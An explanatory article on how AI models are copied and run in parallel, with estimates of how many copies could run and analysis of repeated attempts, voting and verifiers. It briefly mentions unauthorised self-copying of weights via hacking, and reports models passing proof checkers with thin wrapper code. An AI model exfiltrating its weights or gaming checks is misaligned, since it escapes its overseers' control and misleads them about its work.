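# Copying and parallelism as routes to AI capability, and what they mean for oversight

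## What is a copy of an AI, and how does it differ from a second worker?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Producing the file takes months and a great deal of money. Running it is much cheaper, and whoever holds the file can run it as many times at once as their computers allow. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. Copies can divide up a problem, make many attempts at the same problem so that someone can keep the best result, or try out altered versions of the model. A small group of writers began working out the consequences of duplicating a skilled mind long before such models existed, and some expected great danger as well as great wealth.

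### What is in a copy

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. During training, a developer's computers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts and answers well. The weights store what the model has learned of subjects such as contract law or French grammar, as well as its dispositions, such as how readily it refuses a request. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a boundary between a model and the larger product around it, counts weights as part of the model because they change while developers build it and usually stay fixed after release. A user's question is an input to the model rather than part of it.

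A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word. To answer a question, the computer runs all the text so far through the model's weights to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The text so far is the copy's context, which may include the user's request, a contract to review, web search results and everything the copy has already written. The choice of token is usually partly random (a setting called temperature controls how random), so two copies with the same weights and context can produce different answers.

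A copy becomes an agent when it has tools and a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for an AI that can plan, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". An agent fixing a bug in a program might open a file, change a line, run the tests and read the error message. Each result enters the context and affects the next step.

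Suppose a law firm runs two copies of one model and gives the first a lease dispute and the second a merger. Both have the same knowledge of contract law, with the same gaps, but neither has information about the other's case. If the first copy finds that the client has misdated a key letter, the second doesn't have that fact until a person or a program adds it to the second copy's context. The work doesn't change the model's weights, so when the firm deletes the first copy's context, everything that copy worked out about the lease is lost unless the copy saved it elsewhere.

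### The price of a second one

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares producing a second human expert with copying a digital mind. A child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to start doing productive work, and a 2010 estimate put the cost of raising one in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. The only cost of copying a digital mind is access to the hardware that runs it. For a present-day model, that means paying for chips and the electricity to power them.

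The comparison makes the AI look slightly cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the cost of the first copy. Training is a large expense that the developer pays once and spreads over every copy. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected the trade in copyable workers to resemble the software business, where sellers charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover the cost of the first.

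Who can make copies depends on who has the weights. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access, so they decide how many copies run.

A second copy of a model differs from a second expert in more than cost. A new human colleague has studied elsewhere, worked on other cases and made other mistakes, while a new copy adds only working hours and whatever its operator puts into its context. Hanson thought this would put families of copies at a disadvantage in trades that reward creativity, because they would think less diversely, and at an advantage in trades like contract law, where clients might value a large number of standardized workers with a known reputation. The similarity between copies also raises the question of whether they make the same errors.

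### Pausing, branching and merging

An operator can save a copy's context to disk, stop the copy, and resume it a month later exactly where it stopped. The operator can also start several new copies from one saved state. An employer can do neither with an employee. If a task requires reading two thousand pages of engineering records, for example, one copy can read them, and the operator can save its state and start twenty copies from it, each with the same reading in its context and a different question to answer. The copies then diverge as each adds its own findings.

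*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes almost this procedure for software models of human brains: taking a snapshot once the worker has absorbed the relevant information, then using it to make short-lived copies for the subtasks. Shulman's reason was that an emulated person would tire, whereas a fresh copy from the snapshot would start rested. Language models don't tire, but a long context can fill up with irrelevant material, and restarting from a clean saved state is one remedy.

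Putting branches back together is harder. Twenty copies that have each read and written for hours have twenty long contexts, which often won't fit into one. So copies usually merge their work through shared files. Each copy writes down its results for another copy or a person to read, and the others can't see anything it leaves out.

Training is a second way for copies to share what they learn. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that identical instances can pool their raw learning signal by averaging the weight updates each one's experience would produce. This creates a new model that the developer must then deploy, and it does not change the contexts of copies already running. They also warn that watching a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make good ones.

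Operators start most copies. A company that runs a chat service starts one for each conversation, and a researcher might start a hundred on the same problem. Increasingly, though, agents start copies themselves. A lead agent receives a task and breaks it into parts. For each part, it writes instructions and launches a helper to do it, whose context may contain little more than those instructions. The person who approved the task may not have chosen how many helpers would work on it or seen what the lead agent told them. Unauthorised self-copying, in which a system would move its own weights onto computers that nobody had given it, is a separate matter. Sotala listed hacking and malware among the ways a digital mind might obtain hardware.

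### Work that splits and work that does not

How much a second copy adds depends on how many steps of the work can be done at the same time (parallel work) and how many must wait for the result of an earlier step (serial work). Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, explain the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, solvers can fill in many blanks independently, so adding solvers gets it done sooner. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

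Their formal definition depends on how the longest chain of dependent steps grows. A problem with an input of size *N* counts as parallel if it can be solved by a circuit that stays within two limits. The circuit's width, meaning how much it does at once, must grow no faster than some fixed power of *N*. Its depth, meaning how many steps must follow one another, must grow no faster than some fixed power of log *N*. For an input of a million items, log *N* is about 20 in base two, and its cube is only about 8,000. Any problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. The claim that some quickly solvable problems are inherently serial rests on an assumption that most complexity theorists share. It also concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still handle most of the instances that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer to be useful.

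Many jobs contain both parallel and serial work. *What Every Computer Scientist Needs To Know About Parallelization* (2025) gives simulations as an example of work that programmers can divide among processors by region of space. Liu and colleagues class the motion of many interacting bodies as inherently serial, because the state at one moment depends on the state just before it. A weather office, for example, can compute the weather in Spain and Norway at the same time, but it has to compute Wednesday's weather before Thursday's.

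Sotala quotes the standard formula for the consequence, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster than one by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine-tenths of a job can be done in parallel, a thousand processors finish it a little under ten times as fast as one, and a million are barely faster than a thousand. The extra processors may still be worth having, since they can be used to solve a larger version of the problem or produce a more detailed answer.

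The same arithmetic applies to copies, but each copy is itself a serial worker, because it writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. Liu and colleagues argue that this lets step-by-step reasoning solve problems that one pass through the weights can't. Letting one copy reason for longer adds serial steps, while starting more copies adds parallel ones, and using the same amount of computing power in these two ways can give quite different results.

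### Copying among Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could greatly exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across a wide range of fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do tasks that other animals can't.

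Copying leads most directly to the collective form, because it adds intellects of the same quality and speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes the disadvantages of this compared with greater speed. Someone has to be able to divide the task, the parts have to communicate, and no single piece of work gets done faster. If the task is to find one fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once are only a bit quicker than one.

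The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. One possible exception is that groups often contain people with varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide sets this aside because a fast mind could vary its own approach from one hour to the next. The exception is even weaker for copies of one model, because they start with the same knowledge. Copies do have a practical advantage, since an operator with spare chips can start another copy today, while making one copy much faster may need different hardware.

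Bostrom's three forms differ in what the guide calls direct reach, the tasks each can do immediately. Their indirect reach may be the same, since any one of them could eventually build the others. For example, enough copies working on AI research might produce a higher-quality model. We can't predict whether or how quickly that would happen from the number of copies alone, because it also depends on how the research progresses.

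### From emulated brains to "From AGI to ASI"

Early writers had no language models to consider. Hanson imagined uploads, which would be made by scanning a human brain in enough detail to model each small unit and its connections, then running the model on a computer. The upload would behave like the original person, even if nobody understood how the brain works as a whole. If it copied itself, the two minds would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. The copy would need no upbringing or training, so the number of copies would depend on who would pay for them and who would try to stop them. Hanson argued that if one upload trained as a contract lawyer agreed to make copies as long as the pay covered a minimum standard of living, pay for contract lawyers would fall towards that minimum, and a large share of the profession could end up as copies of a single lawyer.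 In *The Age of Em*, Hanson later summarised the premise as training an emulation for some job and then copying it a million times.

Shulman noted that every copy of a saved emulation begins with that emulation's loyalties. Different experiences might change those loyalties, but they have little time to do so if each copy runs only briefly before another from the same saved state replaces it. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the group's aims, and argued that such groups would outcompete more self-concerned workers. In an Oxford seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general. Sotala's survey, two years later, covered both uploads and AI designed from scratch. It treated skill transfer as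 a special case of copying, in which one mind masters a skill and passes just that part of itself to the others.

Some of this applies almost unchanged to current models. A trained model can be copied without being trained again, and these systems ordinarily run as short-lived copies from a fixed starting point. The emulation writers also assumed that a worker would keep learning on the job, as a person does. Current models mostly don't, because their weights are frozen, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the ingredients researchers are still trying to add. A copy that has spent a week on a problem differs from a new one only in its context and files.

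The DeepMind report asks how AI might get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to mean roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It sets the second bar high. An ASI would have to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The report describes four routes, any of which could run alongside the others:

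- scaling up computing power, models and data;
- a change in the basic methods of AI;
- large collectives of agents that together act as one more capable system;
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Copying matters most obviously to collectives of AI agents. A collective could form through something like a market, with many specialised agents trading services, or under central direction. In the extreme case of central direction, every member is a copy of one agent. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only so many others, whereas an AI at the head of a company might communicate with every worker directly. Genewein and colleagues state that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent, though the instances could staff large organisations that are more intelligent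 than the model. They also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence, but that thought experiment relies on speed as well as number.

According to the report, human groups benefit from both parallel effort and diversity, because specialists can do things together that a uniform group can't. Copies of one model provide plenty of parallel effort, but their specialisation is often superficial, because they are the same generalist given different instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how far such a group can become more than the sum of its members.

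## How many copies could run at once, and how fast?

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training a model already has enough chips to run a great many copies. Estimates of millions of copies rest mostly on this difference.

### From training compute to copy-years

A model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to process one token, because the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model after each prediction to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction did. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* in all for training data of *D* tokens.

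Dividing 6*ND* by 2*N* gives 3*D*, so the compute used to train a model is enough to run it on three times as many tokens as there were in the training data. The model's size cancels out because training compute and running compute per token both grow in proportion to it.

If *D* is 30 trillion, the training compute is enough to generate another 90 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second without a break writes about 315 million in a year, so the same compute could run about 285,000 copies for a year each, or 285,000 copy-years. Ten tokens a second is close to a human pace by one measure. In *What will GPT2030 look like?*, a forecast of the language models of 2030, Steinhardt (2023) puts human thinking at 380 words a minute, which is about 500 tokens a minute, or a little over 8 a second. This figure is rough because people think in fragments, and writing them out as full sentences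 would take about ten times as many words.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the developer uses an amount of compute equal to that used in training. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Chips that did the training in three months could do the same amount of computation in the next three, enough to run about 1.1 million copies at once.

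An estimate that starts from the hardware gives a similar number. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an online post by devrandom, considers the cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips on which Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 40, the cluster can run about 1.2 million copies. The close match is partly luck, since these are faster copies of a fairly small model.

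### What the estimate leaves out

The 90 trillion tokens have to cover what a copy reads as well as what it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output as typical of coding agents. At that ratio, the 285,000 copy-years fall to about 11,000. Operators recover much of the loss by storing the results of processing a text and reusing them at the copy's next step.

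For every token a copy writes, the chips must fetch the model's weights and a stored record of that copy's context from memory. One fetch of the weights can serve hundreds of copies at once, but each copy needs its own record, which takes up more memory and takes longer to move as the context grows.

Epoch AI calculated how input length affects the output of all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them. It assumed they were all running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for any one token. (For models like this, *N* counts only the weights in use.) The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, and 500 million with inputs of 128,000. With each user getting at least 35 tokens a second, they could run at most about 570 million copies with the shorter inputs and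 about 14 million with the longer ones.

The 3*D* rule also assumes that chips run copies as efficiently as they train models, which may not be true. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 real test runs, the best match put the chips at 65% of their rated computing speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. 6*ND* doesn't count the compute used for those attempts. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, have started to match or overtake the first stage in compute. If the later stages use as much compute as the first, the total doubles, and so does the number of copy-years that the same amount of compute could run. A developer could also use more chips than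 it trained on. Steinhardt thought an organisation with a strong reason could get enough extra hardware to run ten times as many copies.

With corrections this large in both directions, the rule gives an order of magnitude at best.

### Why published estimates differ so much

Several writers have published figures, for different purposes and with different assumptions. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, used one in an argument about the danger of a large AI population. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave one in *The Adolescence of Technology* when describing the level of AI that worries him. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, started from the chips one company already had. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers the whole world's chips but allots only a small fraction of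 them to the minds it counts.

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million copies for a year each | 10^30 operations to train the first human-level system, 10^14 a second to run it |
| Steinhardt | 1.8 million years of work at human speed (range 0.4 to 10 million) | Training compute forecast for 2030 |
| Denain and colleagues | 7 million digital workers (range 0.4 to about 300 million) | OpenAI's chips and usage in 2025 |
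| Amodei | Millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Cluster sizes projected for about 2027 |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 60,000 to 400 million minds active at once in 2030 | 0.01% or 0.1% of the world's AI compute |

Karnofsky's figure is about a thousand times the 285,000 copy-years above. Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The 3*D* rule would give the same answer at 10 tokens a second only if the developer trained the model on about 33 quadrillion tokens, over a thousand times the 30 trillion assumed earlier. Karnofsky took both compute figures, with some adjustment, from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra rather than starting from a language model. The report uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need.

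Steinhardt started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The compute that trained it could have generated about 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. Steinhardt forecasts that training compute will grow 33,000-fold by 2030. But a developer who uses compute efficiently splits the increase between a bigger model and more data, so each grows only as the square root of the total. Data, and with it the number of copy-years, would therefore grow about 180-fold. Further adjustments, including one for a shortage of good text, lead to the 1.8 million copy-years. Steinhardt found Karnofsky's estimate a bit high for the same reason, since a hundred times the training compute should yield only ten times the copy-years, or 18 million.

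For Denain and colleagues, the main uncertainty is what counts as a worker. They estimate that OpenAI's models were generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute gets through 240,000 in an eight-hour day, so that output would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure the same output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Dividing the chips' computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives about 100,000 people. The highest of these estimates is about 800 times the lowest.

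More recently, Chan and colleagues estimated that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems can do expert-level AI research at about the running costs of today's systems.

Amodei's "millions" fits these calculations, but his speed of 10 to 100 times human is harder to reach. If human thinking runs at about 8 tokens a second, that means roughly 80 to 800 tokens a second. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that leading models wrote about 30 to 60 tokens a second, four to seven times the human rate. (They read far faster.) By that measure, Steinhardt's forecast of five times human speed in 2030 has already come true.

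But tokens per second can overstate how fast a copy works, because a copy that writes faster than a person may need so many tokens that it finishes later. At 40 tokens a second, a copy that needs 100,000 tokens to do an hour of human work takes about 40 minutes, while one that needs a million takes about seven hours.

### How fast the number grows

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends to estimate how fast the number of copies could grow. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a developer that can run 1,000 copies now could run 100 million in five years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate about 25-fold growth a year, based on a tenfold gain in efficiency and a 2.5-fold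 increase in compute for running models.

Both rates assume that developers put all the gains into running more copies of equal ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that developers could instead run fewer but smarter models, or let each copy reason for longer. Much of the growth also depends on software continuing to improve. For a fixed model and context length, Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year, which would turn 1,000 copies into about 450,000 in five years, rather than about 100 million.

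### Would each copy cost too much?

The 3*D* rule counts tokens, and a model that reasons at length may need a huge number of them for one task. At its most expensive setting, OpenAI's o3 model cost around $3,000 a task in late 2024. One objection is that if the first human-level systems cost that much, nobody will run hundreds of millions of them. At $30 per million tokens, $3,000 buys 100 million tokens. The 90 trillion tokens in the example would then cover 900,000 tasks, far fewer than 285,000 workers would complete in a year.

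The objection is valid, but the lower estimates from Denain and colleagues already account for it by counting the tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. They also report that an hour-long debugging task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 in pay for a software engineer. On tasks the model could do, it was still much cheaper than a person, even with long reasoning.

Prices in 2026 support the same conclusion. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens of output in May, and OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much, or $30, according to Epoch AI's comparison. A copy writing 10 tokens a second for a year would cost about $1,300 with Kimi K2.6 and $9,500 with GPT-5.5, plus the cost of what it reads. The largest technology companies could afford a million copies of GPT-5.5, at about $9.5 billion a year, but no company could afford 300 million, at about $2.8 trillion.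 A developer running copies on its own chips would pay less than list price, but it would give up the revenue from selling that capacity to customers.

High prices for a given ability also fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, and they cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a $3,000 task costs under $200 after two years and under $50 after three. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a vast population would appear as soon as the first human-level system did, and much weaker against the claim that one would appear a few years later.

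Costs could stay high if more advanced systems need much more compute. In a contest such as cyber-defence, a cheap model from last year may be no use against an expensive new one. Costs could also stay high if demand outgrows supply. Rough indicators collected by Epoch AI suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold, and Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours.

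### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

An operator can make each copy faster by running fewer of them on the same chips. But one fetch of the weights serves every copy in a batch, so adding copies increases total output up to a point. In Epoch AI's basic calculation for Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 chips reaches its maximum total output at around 870 copies with 8,000-token inputs, and at about 130 with 25,000-token inputs. Beyond that, extra copies only slow the others down.

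Operators can trade away even more copies for speed by spreading each model over more chips. Under Steinhardt's rule, accepting a *k*-fold drop in total output lets each copy run *k*² times faster, so one fast copy replaces *k*³ slow ones. With *k* = 5, an operator replaces 125 copies running at 5 times human speed with a single copy running at 125 times human speed, and total output falls to a fifth.

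The forecast also describes 360,000 agents each doing a year's work in three days. The amount of computation is right, but doing it that fast would take far more machines. By the rule, hardware that runs 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed would run only 14,400 at 125 times, and those would take about two and a half months to do all 360,000 years of work.

Some ways of gaining speed don't require giving up so many copies. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which roughly triples the writing speed when memory is the limiting factor. Specialised chips can also help. devrandom's post cites one that runs a 70-billion-weight model at 300 tokens a second. Smaller models are faster too. In tests for Steinhardt's forecast, a model with 70 million weights wrote nearly 18 times as fast as one with 12 billion, though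 it would be far less capable.

Many slow copies are better for parallel work, such as answering 10,000 unrelated customer complaints, because their total output is larger. For serial work, such as a long proof, a single fast copy may be more useful than 125 slow ones. Speed also helps less when a copy has to wait, and Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit these systems. If an agent thinks for ten minutes and then waits ten minutes for a program to finish its tests, making the agent 25 times faster cuts the cycle from 20 minutes to a little over 10, so the work goes less than twice as fast.

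### Hours without sleep

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,900 of them. A copy that runs nonstop therefore works more than four times as many hours, before any difference in speed. At equal speed and skill, 285,000 copy-years would match about 1.3 million years of full-time employment. The same conversion applies to Steinhardt's years of work, which are also round-the-clock years. The estimate of 7 million digital workers needs no conversion, because Denain and colleagues compared a full day of the models' output with an eight-hour human day.

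OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of the company's own daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That is an average of more than two and a half agents working around the clock.

Most copies won't work continuously, because they won't always have something to do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* counts only minds that are active at a given moment and points out that most lasting AI entities might need to be active only occasionally. An operator could store many more copies than the chips could run at once, and start each one when its work arrived.

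A copy also gets less done overnight if it gets stuck while nobody is awake to help. Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside direction. At five times human speed, someone would have to step in every few hours, day and night.

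## What is gained by trying many times and keeping the best result?

The simplest way to use many copies is to give each the same whole problem and have them work independently. One attempt may succeed by chance where the others fail, and the operator then has to find it. More attempts only cost more money, but recognising the right answer among them can be as hard as solving the original problem.

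### The chance of at least one success

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of being correct, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers call this coverage, or pass@k. If *p* is 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts give 63% coverage and 300 give about 95%. If *p* is 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. (The same arithmetic makes rare misbehaviour likely over enough runs, which matters for safety testing.)

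Nobody knows *p* in advance, so evaluators estimate coverage from a batch of *m* attempts. They count the correct ones and calculate the probability that a random group of *k* attempts from the batch includes at least one correct attempt. If two of five attempts are correct, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 70%.

This method stops working when *k* is larger than the batch. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains that adding more problems to the test doesn't help, because the missing information is how hard each problem is. A problem with no success in 100 attempts might have a *p* of zero, or it might have a *p* of 0.5%, in which case 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Any forecast for 1,000 attempts has to assume something about how many problems of each kind there are.

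### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

Interest in repeated attempts grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on a very large scale. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: school maths, competition maths, programming contests and formal proofs. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made up to 250 attempts at each problem in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real problem reports from software projects. It resolved 15.9% of the reports with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time resolved 43% with a single attempt.

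Some of the biggest increases came from very weak models. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million weights, solved 0.27% of competition maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. A right final answer in maths can be a lucky guess, so Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama model's correct solutions to school maths problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. They did not check Pythia's solutions this way, and luck may have played a larger part there. On the programming contests, every Pythia model still scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

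Repeated attempts could also save money. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of problems for about $11 in total. One attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, resolved 26.7% for $51.

### Why coverage rises slowly over a set of problems

The formula applies to a single problem, and using the average success rate for a whole set of problems gives an answer that is too high. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on half the problems, and once in a thousand attempts on the rest. Its average success rate is about 25%, and from that the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten attempts. But ten attempts would solve nearly all the easier problems and about 1% of the harder ones, so coverage would be about 50%.

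*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from data that Brown and colleagues released. Llama 3 8B solved competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have given 96% coverage. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when difficulty varies, the formula that assumes equal difficulty gives an upper bound on coverage.

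The hardest problems also determine how coverage grows later on. For one problem with a *p* of 1%, every 69 attempts halve the chance that every attempt so far has failed. In a set of problems, the easy ones are soon solved, and the rest have lower and lower success rates. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that the share of unsolved problems then shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*b*), provided that enough problems have success rates close to zero. The exponent *b* depends on how many such problems there are. If *b* is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts in total.

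Schaeffer and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation on real data. The chance of failure on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, while the average over problems followed the slower curve. For one model, none of the tasks were nearly impossible, and its coverage rose faster than that curve.

### Picking the right attempt

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. A user usually needs one answer, so some method has to select it from the attempts.

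An exact checker makes selection easy. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so an operator can stop at the first proof that passes. With a *p* of 1%, that takes 100 attempts on average. But a checker tests only the requirements somebody has written down. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) asked models for programs with Lean proofs that the programs met their specifications. They wanted imperative code, which works step by step and changes stored values as it goes. Some of the programs had valid proofs but were instead thin wrappers around a ready-made function, sometimes one copied from the specification itself. After the researchers added a model judge to reject these, GPT-5's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

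Where no checker exists, the operator can take a vote and return the most common answer. The right answer can win with only 30% of the votes if the rest are scattered over dozens of wrong answers. But if another 40% agree on one wrong answer, the right one loses, and further attempts only make that result more certain. Bay and Yearick prove that, as attempts increase, the accuracy of voting settles at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

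They also measured how large the loss can be, using a public set of 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition maths problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first 64 attempts. Coverage reached 88%, so on 43% of the problems the right answer was among the attempts but voting didn't select it. Brown and colleagues had found the same gap with more attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama 3 8B's coverage of competition maths rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or both together rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

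*ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that have to find the right point to click on a screen. Always choosing the best of eight predictions would have improved accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single prediction. Choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points. When the extra samples did produce a correct point, often only one or two of the eight were correct, and a method that selects by agreement misses those.

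A model can also judge the attempts, by scoring each one or comparing them in pairs. This works on answers too long or varied for a vote, but models often accept the same plausible mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of several judgements can then make the results worse, because it lets through more of the wrong answers that most judges accept. This happens when repeated judging increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. With real judges, it happened on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

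Agents' work is hard to judge too. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and software tool use. Going from one run to four raised coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one run, by about half. When the models had to choose among their own runs, their results were consistently below coverage, and in some cases fell as the number of runs grew. GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally chose less well than the models did among their own runs. Li and colleagues suspect that a model finds its own way of reasoning easier to assess.

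Some reported gains leave out the difficulty of picking the best result. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports an improvement of more than 20 points when a web-browsing agent gets four runs at a task instead of one. That figure measures coverage, which counts a task as solved if any of the runs succeeds, and a model judge decided which runs succeeded. A user would get the full benefit only if the judge were right.

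Judging matters even more when it happens during the work. Some systems score half-finished solutions, drop the weak ones and extend the rest. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out that scoring errors then compound, because dropping a promising start removes everything that would have followed.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones, and *p* is again 1%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 10 right answers and about 50 of the wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. Ten thousand attempts would produce ten times as many right and wrong accepted answers, leaving the percentage unchanged.

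Iyengar derives the general formula. If the operator submits a random one of the accepted answers, the chance that it is right after *N* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*),

where *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all. Here *a* is 1% and *s* is 5.95%.

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance of submitting a right answer |
|---|---|---|
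| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 300 | 95% | 17% |

On an easier problem, where *p* is 50%, about 95% of the answers the same verifier accepts would be right. For the same share to be right when *p* is 1%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Repeated attempts therefore require the most accurate verifier on the problems where a single attempt is least likely to succeed.

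Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) based a critique on this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a few months after *Large Language Monkeys*. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which other researchers had extended with many extra tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extra ones to check which of the accepted programs really worked. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

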